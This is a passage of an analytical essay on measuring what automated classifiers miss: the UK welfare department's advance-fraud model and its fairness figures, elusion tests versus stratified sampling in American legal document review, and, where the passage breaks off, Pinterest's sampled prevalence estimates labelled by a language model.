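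The low-risk sample can also show what the model misses. Suppose staff check 1,000 of 960,000 low-risk requests and refuse 15. Each sampled request has a weight of 960, so about 14,400 requests that staff would have refused went through unchecked. The Wilson interval for that number runs from about 8,700 to 23,600. The department could publish an estimate like this from its own data, but it gives neither the sample size nor the number of sampled requests that staff refused.

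The department does not seem to use the sample in this way. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's most senior official to the MPs who examine public spending, says there is no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure the share of advance requests that are fraudulent. The department instead infers the amount from its wider fraud statistics. But a random sample of requests, checked by staff who do not know the score, would measure that share if it were large enough and correctly weighted. Perhaps the sample is too small, or the department does not consider a refusal good enough evidence of fraud.

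The department has experience with this kind of measurement. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) describes how the department draws statistical samples of five or six benefits each year, and gives its estimate that 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025-26 was overpaid. Those statistics separate suspected fraud, claimants' honest mistakes and officials' errors.

The fairness assessment uses a cruder reference label. It counts a referral as correct if an employee then refused payment, and it describes such requests as confirmed to be fraudulent. An honest claimant whom an employee wrongly turns down therefore counts as a success for the model. If staff have tended to refuse a certain kind of honest request, a model that learned from past outcomes may flag similar requests, and the assessment will count those referrals as correct if staff keep refusing them.

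### Is the model 2.9 times better?

According to the Department for Work and Pensions, the model is "2.9 times more effective" at identifying fraudulent requests than the random sample. The figure comes from comparing the refusal rate for requests that the model flagged with the rate for a sample that combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions".

The natural reading of that phrase is half and half, but this cannot be right. Let $h$ be the share of flagged requests that staff refuse and $l$ the share of unflagged ones. In a sample with equal numbers of each, staff would refuse $(h+l)/2$, and the ratio would be

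$$\frac{h}{(h+l)/2}=\frac{2h}{h+l}\le 2$$

Even if staff never refused a single low-risk request, the model could look only twice as good as the sample. To reach 2.9, the department must have drawn the same fraction of each group, such as 1% of the flagged requests and 1% of the others, or it must have drawn equal numbers and then weighted them. Either way, the sample's refusal rate is an estimate for all the requests that the model scored. (If the department compared the flagged requests with the low-risk ones alone, which is not what it describes, the model would be slightly worse than the figure suggests.)

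Read like this, the figure has a consequence that the department does not mention. If flagged requests have 2.9 times the overall refusal rate, then a model that flags 1% of requests finds 2.9% of those that staff would refuse. In general,

$$\text{recall}=2.9\times\text{share of requests flagged}$$

The department keeps the flagged share secret, but its results by age limit how large that share can be. The model referred claimants aged 66 and over 49.24 times as often as those aged 35 to 44. It can have referred at most 100% of the older group's requests, so it referred at most 2.03% of the younger group's. Claimants aged 35 to 44 were the largest age group, and the model referred no other group under 66 more than 2.80 times as often as them. Even in the most extreme mix of ages that these facts allow, the model flagged at most about 4% of all requests. Its recall was therefore at most about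 12%, ignoring the sampling error in the 2.9.

Precision is harder to estimate, but we can get a rough idea of it. Schofield says staff rejected around 7,000 requests over three years after the model flagged them, or about 2,300 a year. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that obtained internal documents, puts the number of people scored in a year at around one million. If 2024-25 was a typical year, these are the possibilities.

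| Share of requests flagged | Precision (flagged requests that staff refuse) | All requests that staff would refuse | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 8% | 3% |
| 2% | 12% | 4% | 6% |
| 4% | 6% | 2% | 12% |

The top row is near the limit of what the figures support, because the department's highest estimate of fraud and error in advances is 7.5% (£60 million out of £0.8 billion). In every row, staff pay more than three quarters of the people the model refers. If staff had refused twice as many referrals in 2024-25 as in an average year, the values in the two middle columns would double, but recall would stay the same.

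So a model can be 2.9 times better than chance and still be wrong about most of the people it flags and miss most of the fraud. It may still be worth using, because staff who have time for only a few checks find nearly three times as much per check with the model as without it. But a reader who sees "around 3 times more effective" can't tell that the model misses at least 88% of the refusable requests, which other controls may not catch either.

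The figure also has no confidence interval, and the uncertainty could be large. Suppose staff refused 4.6% of the flagged requests and 16 of the 1,000 requests in the random sample. The ratio is 2.9, but the Wilson interval for the sample's refusal rate is 1.0% to 2.6%, so the true ratio could be from about 1.8 to 4.7.

The claim that the model "contributed to more than halving" advances fraud has even less support. Schofield gives a range of £20 million to £85 million for 2021-22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024-25. These ranges overlap, so fraud may not have fallen at all. The National Audit Office's earlier figure was higher but was based on a narrower definition. Schofield says the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts the savings from all the department's counter-fraud work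 over a similar period at £4.5 billion, roughly a thousand times as much.

### How the department chose its reporting axes

The Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex. The Department for Work and Pensions measured the model's results for only one of them, age, which it could work out from the date of birth on the claim.

Claimants can choose to answer an equality questionnaire that covers other characteristics. The department analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have given an answer other than "prefer not to say". It applies this threshold separately to the claimants whom the model flagged, and their response rate was below 70%. The department therefore left sex, race, religion and sexual orientation out of the assessment.

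Non-response is a problem because people who skip the questions may differ from people who answer them, but an auditor can calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. Suppose 60% of flagged claimants answered, and 20% of those belonged to an ethnic minority that was known to make up 10% of everyone scored. The minority would make up 12% of all flagged claimants if none of the people who didn't answer belonged to it, and 52% if all of them did. That range is very wide, but all of it is above 10%, so it would establish that the model flagged the minority disproportionately. The department's threshold rules out publishing such a result. The department could also follow up a random sample of the people who had not answered, which would cost far less than raising the response rate for everyone.

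The department then added three characteristics that it says are not protected. The first is nationality, although race includes nationality under section 9 of the Act. The department groups claimants only as UK or non-UK, which could hide large differences between non-UK nationalities. For example, if the model referred one nationality, making up a twentieth of non-UK claimants, at 20 times the UK rate and all the others at 1.34 times, the table would still show the published ratio of 2.27.

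The other two are whether the claim comes from a couple and whether the claimant has reported an illness. The department says that neither can stand in for a protected characteristic, because a couple may not be married and an illness may not amount to a disability. This is legally correct. But the February 2024 assessment, which the department released under freedom of information rules, found statistically significant disparities for "all the protected characteristics analysed", which were age, disability, marital status and nationality, Computer Weekly reported. Big Brother Watch also says that the department has used these measures as proxies for ethnicity, marital status and disability. By July 2025 the department no longer labelled three of the four as protected, so it no longer counted a disparity in them as evidence about a protected group.

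The 2025 assessment is much more useful in another respect, because it gives ratios for each group, though it still omits the rates and numbers behind them. The department had blacked out the 2024 results so heavily that readers could not tell which age groups the model flagged most often, or whether it flagged disabled people more or less often than non-disabled people.

For each ratio, the department used the largest group as the comparator, following government guidance that this makes the estimates more robust. It calls a disparity "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25, a rule of thumb from American hiring law. By this method, claimants aged 45 to 54 have a notable referral ratio (1.35) but not a notable ratio of correct referrals (0.86). If the department had compared them with claimants aged 25 to 34, the referral ratio would have been 1.19, which is not notable, and the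 ratio of correct referrals would have been 0.70, which is. Neither comparator is wrong, so whether a disparity is called notable depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

### Who is wrongly referred

The first two columns of numbers below are the department's. The referral ratio compares how often the model flags each group, and the correct-referral ratio compares how often staff then refuse payment, so it is a ratio of two precisions. The last two columns estimate how often each group faces a wrong referral, meaning one that ends with staff approving the advance. The department does not give this estimate.

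The calculation is simple. Suppose a share $p$ of the comparator group's referrals is correct, so that $1-p$ is wrong. For a group with referral ratio $R$ and correct-referral ratio $C$, a share $Cp$ of referrals is correct and $1-Cp$ is wrong. Per request scored, the group therefore faces

$$\frac{R(1-Cp)}{1-p}$$

times as many wrong referrals as the comparator. The department does not publish $p$, so the table shows two values, of which 10% is much closer to the estimates above.

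| Group | Comparator | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio | Wrong referrals if $p$ = 10% | Wrong referrals if $p$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-24 | 35-44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| 25-34 | 35-44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| 45-54 | 35-44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| 55-65 | 35-44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2.93 | 3.98 |
| 66 and over | 35-44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 53 | 87 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.28 | 2.34 |
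| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.46 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Every published ratio except the 0.97 differs significantly from 1. The department rightly advises caution about the result for the oldest group, which makes up 0.1% of the data. The group is so small because people over 65 can usually get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from an older benefit. The result for claimants aged 55 to 65 doesn't need the same caution. The model refers them nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and staff then refuse referred claimants in the older group at little more than half the rate of those in the younger group.

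The department calls a result good when both ratios move in the same direction, because it thinks the model should refer a group more often if fraud is more common there. But the correct-referral ratio covers only requests that the model has already flagged, so it reflects how often those flags were correct, not how common fraud is in the group.

For couples, both ratios are below 1, so the department considers the result good and takes it as a sign that the model works. But multiplying the ratios gives 0.20, which means that the model finds only a fifth as many refusable requests per thousand from couples as from single claimants, while referring couples 83% as often. The department's rule misses this problem because it takes into account only whether the ratios are on the same side of 1, not how far apart they are.

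Whether couples face more wrong referrals than single people depends on $p$. The formula becomes $0.83(1-0.24p)/(1-p)$, which passes 1 when $p$ reaches about 0.21. If the model is right about more than roughly a fifth of the single claimants it refers, it wrongly refers couples more often than single people, even though the referral ratio of 0.83 seems to favour couples. The earlier estimates of precision, 6% to 23%, mostly fall below that point, so couples are probably no worse off. The department has the number that would settle this, but its rule would have produced the same verdict whichever group was worse off.

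The youngest claimants also get a good result under the rule because both of their ratios are above 1, but they face more wrong referrals than the comparator group unless $p$ exceeds about 66%. People who reported an illness also get a good result, and they do face fewer wrong referrals than their comparator group for any $p$ below about 79%. This is evidence against a common criticism that the model singles out disabled people, to the extent that reported illness indicates disability.

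A better test would be whether the correct-referral ratio is close to 1, because a model that applies the same standard of evidence to everyone should be right roughly as often for one group as for another. The test is imperfect, because a model that applies one cut-off to everybody can still be right more often about a group in which many requests score far above it. But a ratio of 0.24 should be explained, and the department's rule allows it without an explanation.

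Non-UK nationals have the best result on this test, since staff refuse them after a referral almost exactly as often as UK nationals. Yet the Department for Work and Pensions lists this among its inconsistent results, and in one passage says non-UK nationals have a "reduced likelihood of those referrals being correct", which its own table does not support. The concern is that, even with equal precision, an advance request from a non-UK national is still about 2.3 times as likely to end in a wrong referral. If fraud is more common among requests that give a non-UK nationality, the department cannot easily equalise both precision and the rate of wrong referrals, and would have to say which matters more.

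### The department's defence and its critics

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it could reasonably keep using the model. Its main argument is that an employee always makes the decision. A refusal does not end the underlying benefit claim, and claimants can appeal or ask again. Checking everyone would inconvenience far more people than checking only the riskiest.

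It adds that a referral delays honest claimants only briefly. The median delay is one day for those whom staff approve, compared with none for people who pass every fraud control. This is reassuring about the typical case, but the slowest tenth could have waited a fortnight without changing the median, and the figure excludes anyone whom staff wrongly refused. People ask for advances because they are short of money, so the department should publish the longest delays too.

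Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, is quoted by Trendall as arguing that the small savings undermine the case for the model and raise questions about its "proportionality". Trendall also reports that the department would not say whether the savings exceed the cost of the tool. Selman's point is strong, because the fairness assessment relies on the scale of advances fraud to justify the disparities, but the model has prevented very little of that fraud. The department could answer that the prospect of a check deters fraudsters, but it has published no estimate of that effect.

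Amnesty International, also quoted by Trendall, told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That fairly describes the current assessment, but it goes too far if it means that nobody could test the systems, since the obstacles are an optional questionnaire and a threshold that the department set itself. Big Brother Watch wants the department to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. Public Law Project (2024) went further and argued that using automation to sort advance requests was unlawful, in a letter threatening legal action on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, another charity.

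*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA, which protects the rights of European citizens living in the UK, looked into the model through meetings and a site visit. The IMA accepted that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model" and took no further action. It could not publish the evidence because the department had classified it. The finding may well be true, but it does not explain the ratio of 2.27. A model that does not use nationality can still flag non-UK nationals more often if it uses something correlated with nationality, such as a short record of earlier claims. The IMA also concluded that European citizens are at no increased risk of disadvantage. The published figures cannot confirm this because they put all non-UK nationals into one group.

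### What the department has disclosed since

Much of what outsiders know about the model came out under sustained pressure. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, examined 51 freedom of information requests about the department's automated fraud detection and found that it had fully answered seven. Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticised the department for mentioning a fairness analysis of the advances model in its 2023-24 annual report without publishing the results. In December 2024 a minister refused to release the equality impact assessment done before the model was introduced, saying that releasing it would make the model less effective (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2024). Seven months later the department published the ratios by age and nationality.

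In the 2025 assessment, the department promised to retrain the model and then repeat the analysis. Its transparency record states a general policy of retraining the model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities. The February 2024 assessment had already found such disparities, and in it the department promised further assessments every quarter, each with a decision on whether to keep the model running. If the department kept to that schedule, it has carried out several assessments that the public has not seen.

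In April 2026 Trendall reported that an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year would give details of the retraining. The department's most senior official wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July, and the committee published the letter on 3 September (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026). No fairness assessment later than the July 2025 one appears to have been published, so the public cannot yet compare the ratios before and after retraining.

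The department is also testing a machine-learning model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, told the outlet that only 21% of such reviews find a payment error. If the department also reviewed a random sample of the claims that the new model does not select, and published the number of errors found, outsiders could calculate the model's recall directly.

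## Machine review of documents in lawsuits

Unlike Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, a party that uses software to search its files for an American lawsuit often has to sample the documents the software rejected and disclose the result to its opponent.

Before a trial, each side can ask the other for documents relevant to the dispute, a process called *discovery*. A company may hold millions of emails and files. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues calculate in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) that someone who reads 300 documents a day would need nine years to read a million. Many parties therefore use *technology-assisted review*, or TAR. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from those labels to score the rest for relevance. Nobody reads the documents with low scores, and the opponent never receives them.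 A federal court in New York approved the practice in 2012.

In a lawsuit, the audited party picks the software and decides when to stop the review, and its own lawyers usually label the sample. Yet that party may gain if a damaging email stays among the discarded documents. The opponent cannot search those documents and mainly wants to know the recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found.

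### The elusion test

The usual way to estimate recall is an *elusion test*. When the review is over, the party draws a random sample of the discarded documents, and reviewers count the relevant ones. Their share of the sample is the elusion rate, $e$. If the party found $F$ relevant documents and discarded $D$ documents, then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{F}{F+eD}$$

Suppose a party has 1,000,000 documents. It keeps 100,000, of which 80,000 are relevant, and discards 900,000. Reviewers read 2,000 of the discarded documents and find 20 relevant ones. Elusion is 1%, so the discarded documents include about 9,000 relevant ones, and recall is 80,000 out of 89,000, or about 90%.

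With $F$ and $D$ fixed, recall depends only on $e$ and falls as $e$ rises, so an auditor can get a range for recall by calculating an interval for $e$ and putting each end into the formula. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 20 in 2,000 runs from 0.61% to 1.54%, which means between 5,500 and 13,900 missed documents and recall between 85% and 94%. This range reflects only the sampling error in the discarded pile and takes the 80,000 as given.

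The same elusion rate can occur with very different levels of recall, so a rate of 1% does not mean that the party found 99% of the relevant documents.

| Relevant documents kept | Elusion | Estimated number missed | Recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 90% | 85% to 94% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 36% | 27% to 48% |

In the bottom row, 1.4% of the million documents are relevant. A program that discarded 900,000 documents at random would have an elusion rate of 1.4% and a recall of 10%, so even a useless search would have an elusion rate that looks low. A party could also halve its elusion rate by adding 900,000 newsletters to the collection and discarding them all, without finding another relevant document.

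Lilith Bat-Leah, who works for an e-discovery company, gives a similar example in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* (2020), published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. Reviewers find 5 relevant documents in a sample of 383 from a pile of 100,000, so the party has missed between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. Recall would be between 91% and 99% if the party had found 30,000 relevant documents, and between 57% and 91% if it had found 4,000.

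Bat-Leah therefore recommends working backwards from the recall that the party needs to show. To show recall of at least $R$, the party must establish that elusion is below

$$\frac{F(1-R)}{R\,D}$$

With 4,000 documents found and a target of 75%, the limit is 1.33%, and a sample of 1,078 documents with no more than seven relevant ones is enough. In the bottom row of the table, the limit would be 0.19%, and reviewers would have to read about 1,600 documents to show that the rate is below it, even if none of them were relevant.

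Lawyers often choose the sample size from a margin of error instead. A typical elusion sample has 2,395 documents, according to O'Halloran and colleagues. This gives a margin of at most two percentage points on the elusion rate. But in a pile of 900,000 documents, two percentage points is 18,000 documents, more than all the relevant documents in the second example. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that quoting such a margin strongly implies that the estimate of recall is equally precise.

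Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that a sample with no relevant documents can give a misleading impression of perfect recall. If reviewers find nothing relevant in 2,000 documents from the pile of 900,000, the pile could still hold about 1,350 relevant ones. A party that had found only 500 relevant documents might then have a recall of 27%.

### Documents that reviewers read and rejected

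So far the example has had two piles, but most reviews have three. In *continuous active learning*, a common form of TAR, the program keeps sending reviewers the highest-scoring unread documents and learns from each decision until few relevant ones turn up. This leaves three piles: documents that reviewers judged relevant, documents they read and rejected, and documents nobody read. An elusion test samples only the unread pile and assumes that every decision in the other two was right.

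In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest uses invented numbers to show how much this can matter. Forrest is an e-discovery consultant who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in several large cases.

| | Called relevant | Read and rejected | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
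| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test would use only the right-hand column and the count of 250,000, giving a recall of 76%. The estimate from all three samples is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Sampling error can't account for the gap, because the 95% ranges are roughly 70% to 81% for the elusion test and 35% to 40% for the three samples. Forrest's example assumes a very bad review, in which 40% of the rejected documents were relevant. If only 4% were relevant, the estimate from all three samples would be 67%, still nine points below the elusion result.

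The sample sizes in the table come from Magistrate Judge Gilbert's order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an American case against chicken producers. Maura Grossman, a TAR specialist whom the court had appointed as special master to help manage the case, also signed the order. Under the order's validation protocol, the party draws 500 documents from those it identified as relevant, 500 from those that human reviewers rejected, and 2,000 from those that the software excluded. If people review every document, the party draws 500 from the relevant documents and 2,500 from the rejected ones. Both samples are stratified, and the estimate of recall weights each stratum by its size.

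The party then mixes the 3,000 documents together and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case. The lawyer does not see a document's stratum or any earlier label. In an elusion test, by contrast, the reviewer knows that the software has rejected every document in the sample and that each relevant one will make the review look worse.

The opponent receives a table of all 3,000 verdicts, the recall estimate, and copies of the relevant documents the review missed, except those protected by legal privilege. Gilbert treated recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but not as decisive. The two sides must also consider whether the missed documents contain anything new or important. If they cannot agree on whether to continue the review, the special master decides.

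The protocol has two gaps. It does not require a confidence interval, although a result near 70% can be very uncertain. If a party had found 20,000 relevant documents, and a sample of 2,000 of the 900,000 it discarded contained 19 more, estimated recall would be 70%, with a confidence interval from 60% to 80%. Also, the lawyer who labels the sample may work for the audited party and may have taken part in the original review. The opponent gets copies only of the documents this lawyer called relevant, so it cannot check the ones the lawyer rejected. A neutral expert could re-read a random selection of those.

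### A test on 169,000 documents

O'Halloran and colleagues compared the two kinds of test during an Irish lawsuit over the accounts of a failed insurance company. The parties had about 300 million documents, and the study used 169,000 of them, from the files of three company administrators. The researchers grouped the opponent's 55 requests into ten categories. Ten barristers then searched for each category with two programs, one by Grossman and her colleague Gordon Cormack and one a leading commercial tool. They were to stop when less than 5% of the documents were relevant in three successive batches of 200.

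For the stratified test, the researchers divided the documents into eleven groups according to which program had found them and how the barristers had labelled them. An independent reviewer, who did not know the earlier labels, read 400 documents from each of ten groups and 1,600 from the group that neither program had found. For the commercial tool, the researchers also ran the elusion test that its maker recommends. The original barristers labelled the elusion sample, and other reviewers then labelled the same documents. The case settled before the researchers could finish, so the stratified results cover six categories.

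| Category | Grossman and Cormack's tool, stratified | Commercial tool, stratified | Commercial tool, elusion test by original reviewers | Same elusion sample, other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 87% | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 56% | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 78% | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 59% | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 93% | 55% | 91% | 40% |

The original reviewers' elusion test gave recall estimates for the commercial tool that were 16 to 36 points higher than the stratified test's in five of the six categories and 14 points lower in category 4. Three categories would have exceeded the 70% to 80% range in the Broiler Chicken order under the elusion test, but none would have reached it under the stratified test.

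O'Halloran and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. One is that the sample is tiny compared with the collection, but the real difficulty is that it contains few relevant documents. Their point that an elusion test treats every earlier verdict as correct is stronger. They also suspect the reviewers of bias. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, a companion paper by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, argues that reviewers have an incentive to define relevance more strictly in an elusion sample, because every relevant document they find lowers the recall.

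The second round of labels only partly supports the idea that the original reviewers were protecting their own work. If they had been, other reviewers should have found more missed documents, but they did so in only three of the ten categories and found fewer in six. In category 9, one of those three, recall fell from 91% to 40%. If the sample had the typical 2,395 documents, the original reviewers called about two of them relevant and the second group about 24. Chance in drawing the sample cannot explain this difference, since both groups read the same documents.

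The barristers also disagreed often during the main review. Pairs who read the same documents agreed on between 56% and 97% of them, depending on the category. In a category that four people reviewed, one was still marking nearly every document relevant when two of the others were finding almost none. Harbison and colleagues conclude that recall is useful for comparing two systems on the same documents but should not serve as an absolute standard.

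Mistakes by the independent reviewer can also distort a stratified estimate. Suppose a party has found all 80,000 relevant documents, and the reviewer wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant documents as relevant. A sample of 2,000 from the 900,000 discarded documents would contain about 20 documents wrongly marked relevant, and recall would appear to be 90% instead of 100%. O'Halloran and colleagues therefore claim too much when they call the blind estimate "defensible and accurate". A second blind reading of the documents in dispute would help.

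There are other reasons for caution about the exact figures. Grossman and Cormack co-wrote the study and made the program that did better, and the team was trying to convince a court that this program was no worse than the commercial tool. The study gives no confidence intervals for recall. Harbison and colleagues also report different stratified results for the commercial tool, 73% instead of 65% in category 1 and 88% instead of 69% in category 3, without explaining the change. The higher figures nearly close the gap between the two tests in category 3 but still leave a gap of 21 points in category 1. The study is good evidence that an elusion test can be badly wrong, but it doesn't reliably measure how wrong such a test usually is.

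### The case for the simpler test

An elusion test requires less reading and is easier to plan. Bat-Leah compares it with a *control set*, a random sample of the whole collection. If 3% of documents are relevant, a party would have to read about 5,000 to estimate recall to within five points, because only about 150 of them would be relevant. The elusion test in her example required reading 1,078 documents.

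This argument is good against a plain random sample but weaker against the Broiler Chicken protocol, which samples the relevant documents separately and so does not have to search for them. Adding 1,000 documents to an elusion sample of 2,000 would take one reviewer three or four days. That is little work in a dispute over millions of documents, and Gilbert allowed parties to ask for smaller samples where the burden would be disproportionate. Sampling the discarded documents according to their classifier scores can reduce the work further, as the accuracy figures under the EU Digital Services Act will show.

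The elusion test is also useful as a first check. If reviewers label the sample correctly, errors in the earlier verdicts can only make the estimate of recall too high, since wrongly accepted documents inflate the number found and wrongly rejected ones don't count as missed. A poor elusion result is therefore enough reason to continue the review, and the party can wait to draw the larger sample until the elusion result is good.

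Another defence is that missed documents rarely matter. *FOMO* (2021) considers a party that has found 100,000 relevant documents at 70% recall. A topic absent from all 100,000 probably occurs in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 documents. The paper estimates a 3.6% probability that such a topic is absent from the found documents but present in the missed ones.

The calculation assumes that a topic is as common among the missed documents as among the found ones. But a program that learns from examples may miss a whole type of document because it looks unlike those examples. If executives discussed a price agreement only in short, coded messages, the software could find every formal report about prices and none of those messages. Looking at the content of the missed documents, as the protocol requires, addresses this concern better than a higher recall target would, though a sample can easily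 miss a handful of messages.

### Documents removed before the review

The Broiler Chicken protocol measures recall only within the collection, which Gilbert defined as the documents left after keyword searches and other filters. The protocol assumes that someone has already established that this collection is complete. The parties could filter by agreed dates, search terms and *custodians*, the people whose files a party searches. A party that used any other filter had to disclose it.

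Suppose the party in the first example had started with three million documents and removed the two million that contained no agreed keyword, leaving the million it searched. If 4% of the removed documents were relevant, the party lost another 80,000 relevant documents before the review began. Recall would still be 90% for the documents it searched, but only 47% for everything its opponent had requested (80,000 out of 169,000 relevant documents). Sampling the remaining million could not detect this loss, because the removed documents are outside the sampling frame.

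When one filter follows another, their recalls multiply. In an example by Forrest, search terms find 50% of the relevant documents and TAR finds 70% of those, so the whole process finds 35%. He calls 50% generous for search terms. O'Halloran and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents but had found only 20%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* defines recall over the entire collection, whatever mixture of keywords, software and human reading a party uses.

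If the opponent asked only for documents from 2015 to 2018, a filter for those years removes nothing that it requested. A keyword filter, however, can remove documents that fall within the request but use different words. The party still has those documents, so it could sample them as a fourth stratum. In the example above, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 80 relevant ones. Limits on custodians are harder to check because the party may never have collected anyone else's files, in which case there is no list to sample from.

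Gilbert let the requesting side propose a limited number of custodians whose email the other party would not filter by keyword before using TAR. Keyword filtering before TAR still causes disputes. In July 2026, the parties to a lawsuit involving the healthcare company Zelis told a court in their *Joint Status Report* (2026) that they disagreed about how to validate both the search terms and the TAR process.

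### Recent rulings and generative AI

Some American courts now require the full stratified sample. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh settled a dispute over Express Scripts' use of TAR in April 2025. The company, which manages prescription drug benefits, wanted to rely on an elusion sample. Singh was reluctant to impose an opponent's method on the party doing the search, since that party usually knows best how to search its own files. But she found that the proposal risked "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations", in a passage Forrest quotes, and ordered the Broiler Chicken process. Forrest adds that a court handling sexual assault claims against Uber also rejected an elusion-only proposal and required the same three sample sizes.

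Other courts have been less demanding. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) lists rulings from 2018 and 2023 that describe elusion testing as a way to validate a review. It also notes that the Uber court required the parties to disclose recall but declined to set a minimum.

A large language model can classify each document using a written description of what is relevant, without first learning from thousands of documents labeled by lawyers. In the National Law Review in 2024, Grossman, Cormack and Jason Baron questioned the suggestion by some supporters of generative AI that this removes the need for elaborate validation. The Broiler Chicken protocol already applied equally to software and to purely human review, and its arithmetic does not depend on how a document came to be discarded.

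Ahmadia and colleagues likewise treat generative AI as TAR with a new classification engine. For reviews that combine several methods, they recommend a single validation sample drawn from the whole collection. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells both active-learning and generative tools. Forrest believes Relativity made the commercial tool in the Irish study. The recommendation suggests that critics of elusion tests are no longer the only people who support broader sampling.

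The law firm Redgrave compared Relativity's two tools in a working paper of June 2026, which Forrest quotes at length. For the active-learning review, an elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software reported a recall of 100%. When an expert read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the review had classified each document, recall for the same review was 64%. According to the paper, the elusion sample could not include relevant documents that contract reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. The 64% therefore measures the software and the reviewers together, and it applies to the active-learning review, not to the generative tool.

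If a language model judges every document and nobody reads its choices before the party hands them over, no documents will have been read and rejected by people. A sample of the discarded documents would then cover everything the model missed, which removes one of the main objections to the elusion test. The objection applies again if lawyers screen the documents that the model selected. The party must also avoid validating the model on documents that it used to improve the instructions, because it will have corrected the mistakes in those documents but not necessarily similar mistakes elsewhere. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, make the same point about older software, where the same judgments often train the program, determine when to stop and then measure the result. They propose building blind assessments into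 the review from the start.

In August 2025, the parties in a lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2025) that the company could use one validation sample for both that case and another. Sharing a sample saves work and is sound if both cases involve the same document collection and the same requests. If the requests differ, a document may be relevant in one case and irrelevant in the other, so reviewers have to label the sample separately for each.

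## Pinterest's daily estimate of rule-breaking content

Pinterest, a platform on which people save and share images, has estimated daily for over a year how much of what users see breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. It typically labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for a single policy, because a large language model does the reading. Under the Broiler Chicken protocol, a lawyer labels 3,000 documents once, at the end of a review.

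Pinterest estimates prevalence, counted in views:

$$\theta=\frac{\sum_j C_jY_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

$C_j$ is the number of views that item $j$ received that day, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. If 1,000 of a million views went to violating items, prevalence is 0.1%. The population is every item users viewed that day, so the estimate covers violating items that Pinterest's moderation missed or removed too late. It cannot measure how often moderation removes acceptable items, because users no longer see removed items.

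A platform can't get prevalence from its counts of user reports and removals. Many users never report what they see, and people who went looking for forbidden content have no reason to report it. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports. Removals rise when users post more violating content, but also when the platform gets better at finding it. As Meta explained in *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019), removals count what it took down, while prevalence measures what it has not yet identified. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Meta also reported a "proactive rate" of over 97%, meaning that it found over 97% of the content it acted on before any user reported it. The company conceded that this rate does not show what it missed, a limitation shared by audits that check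 only flagged claims.

### A separate sampling rate for each item

Violating content is rare, so a plain random sample would consist almost entirely of acceptable items. Pinterest's existing safety models give each item a risk score $s_j$, and the company uses it to calculate a *sampling weight*:

$$w_j=C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\epsilon)$$

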